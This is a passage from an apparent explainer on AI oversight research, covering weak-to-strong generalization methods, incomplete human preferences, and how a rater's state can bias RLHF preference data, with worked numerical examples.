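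The explanation doesn't hold for every task. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to learn any mathematical reasoning from weaker models. The paper also proves, within its theoretical framework, that training on weak labels doesn't lead to the right answers even with unlimited data. It proposes a method that has better theoretical properties but is impractical.

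Several newer methods try to use only the more reliable part of the supervision. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a program to predict from the weak teacher's internal states whether each label is correct, and keeps the labels predicted to be correct. If a teacher labels 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, a filter that keeps 90 per cent of the correct labels and 20 per cent of the wrong ones leaves 630 correct and 60 wrong, which raises the share of correct labels from 70 to 91 per cent. The paper also uses each trained student as the next teacher, and reports that this works better than training the final student directly on the first teacher's labels. But if the filter kept labels that reflect a wrong belief, every later student could inherit that belief.

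*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) looks at the student instead, and stresses finding out whether the strong model can already answer correctly. If it can, copying a wrong label only replaces a right answer with a wrong one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* deals with weak teachers whose training data differed from the student's. Its method, RAVEN, combines several teachers and gradually gives more weight to the more reliable ones during the student's training. As with the advisers who all repeated the same forecast, weighting can't correct a mistake that all the teachers share.

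These methods address errors in a model's labels, but a person's errors may follow different patterns. For instance, a rater may lose focus when tired or be misled by a confident tone. Results with weak models are therefore only indirect evidence about human overseers.

### When there is no complete preference to report

Weak-to-strong experiments can count mistakes because their questions have correct answers. The off-switch game and the study of obedient robots similarly assume that the person has a true preference for the robot to discover, even if they can't write it down. One objection is that people may not have complete preferences, because they know what they like in familiar situations but may never have formed a view about unfamiliar ones.

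For example, someone might tell a program that they want a shorter journey to work, and repeat this when asked if they are sure, without having considered that the flat could be beside a motorway and far from their friends. A program that assumes people know their preferences would take the second answer as confirmation and start looking for flats near the office. If it instead treated the answer as incomplete, it would describe such a flat and ask again. The person might then have to decide for the first time whether they would accept that flat, and the program's description could affect their decision. Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want assumes that a preference exists, but in this case the person may not have one yet.

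Standard practice treats disagreement between raters as noise around one stable preference, so a designer can collect more ratings and combine them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the alternative hypothesis that preferences shift with the rater's state, and sets out what evidence would support or weaken it.

Suppose rested raters choose a detailed answer over a short one 70 per cent of the time, and tired raters choose the short one 70 per cent of the time. If two-thirds of the ratings came from tired raters, the short answer would be chosen about 57 per cent of the time. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions would make this figure more precise, but it would still depend on the share that came from tired raters. Datasets often record when a rating was given, but usually not the rater's state or what the rater had seen beforehand, so a designer would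 find it hard to tell a shift in raters' preferences from ordinary noise.
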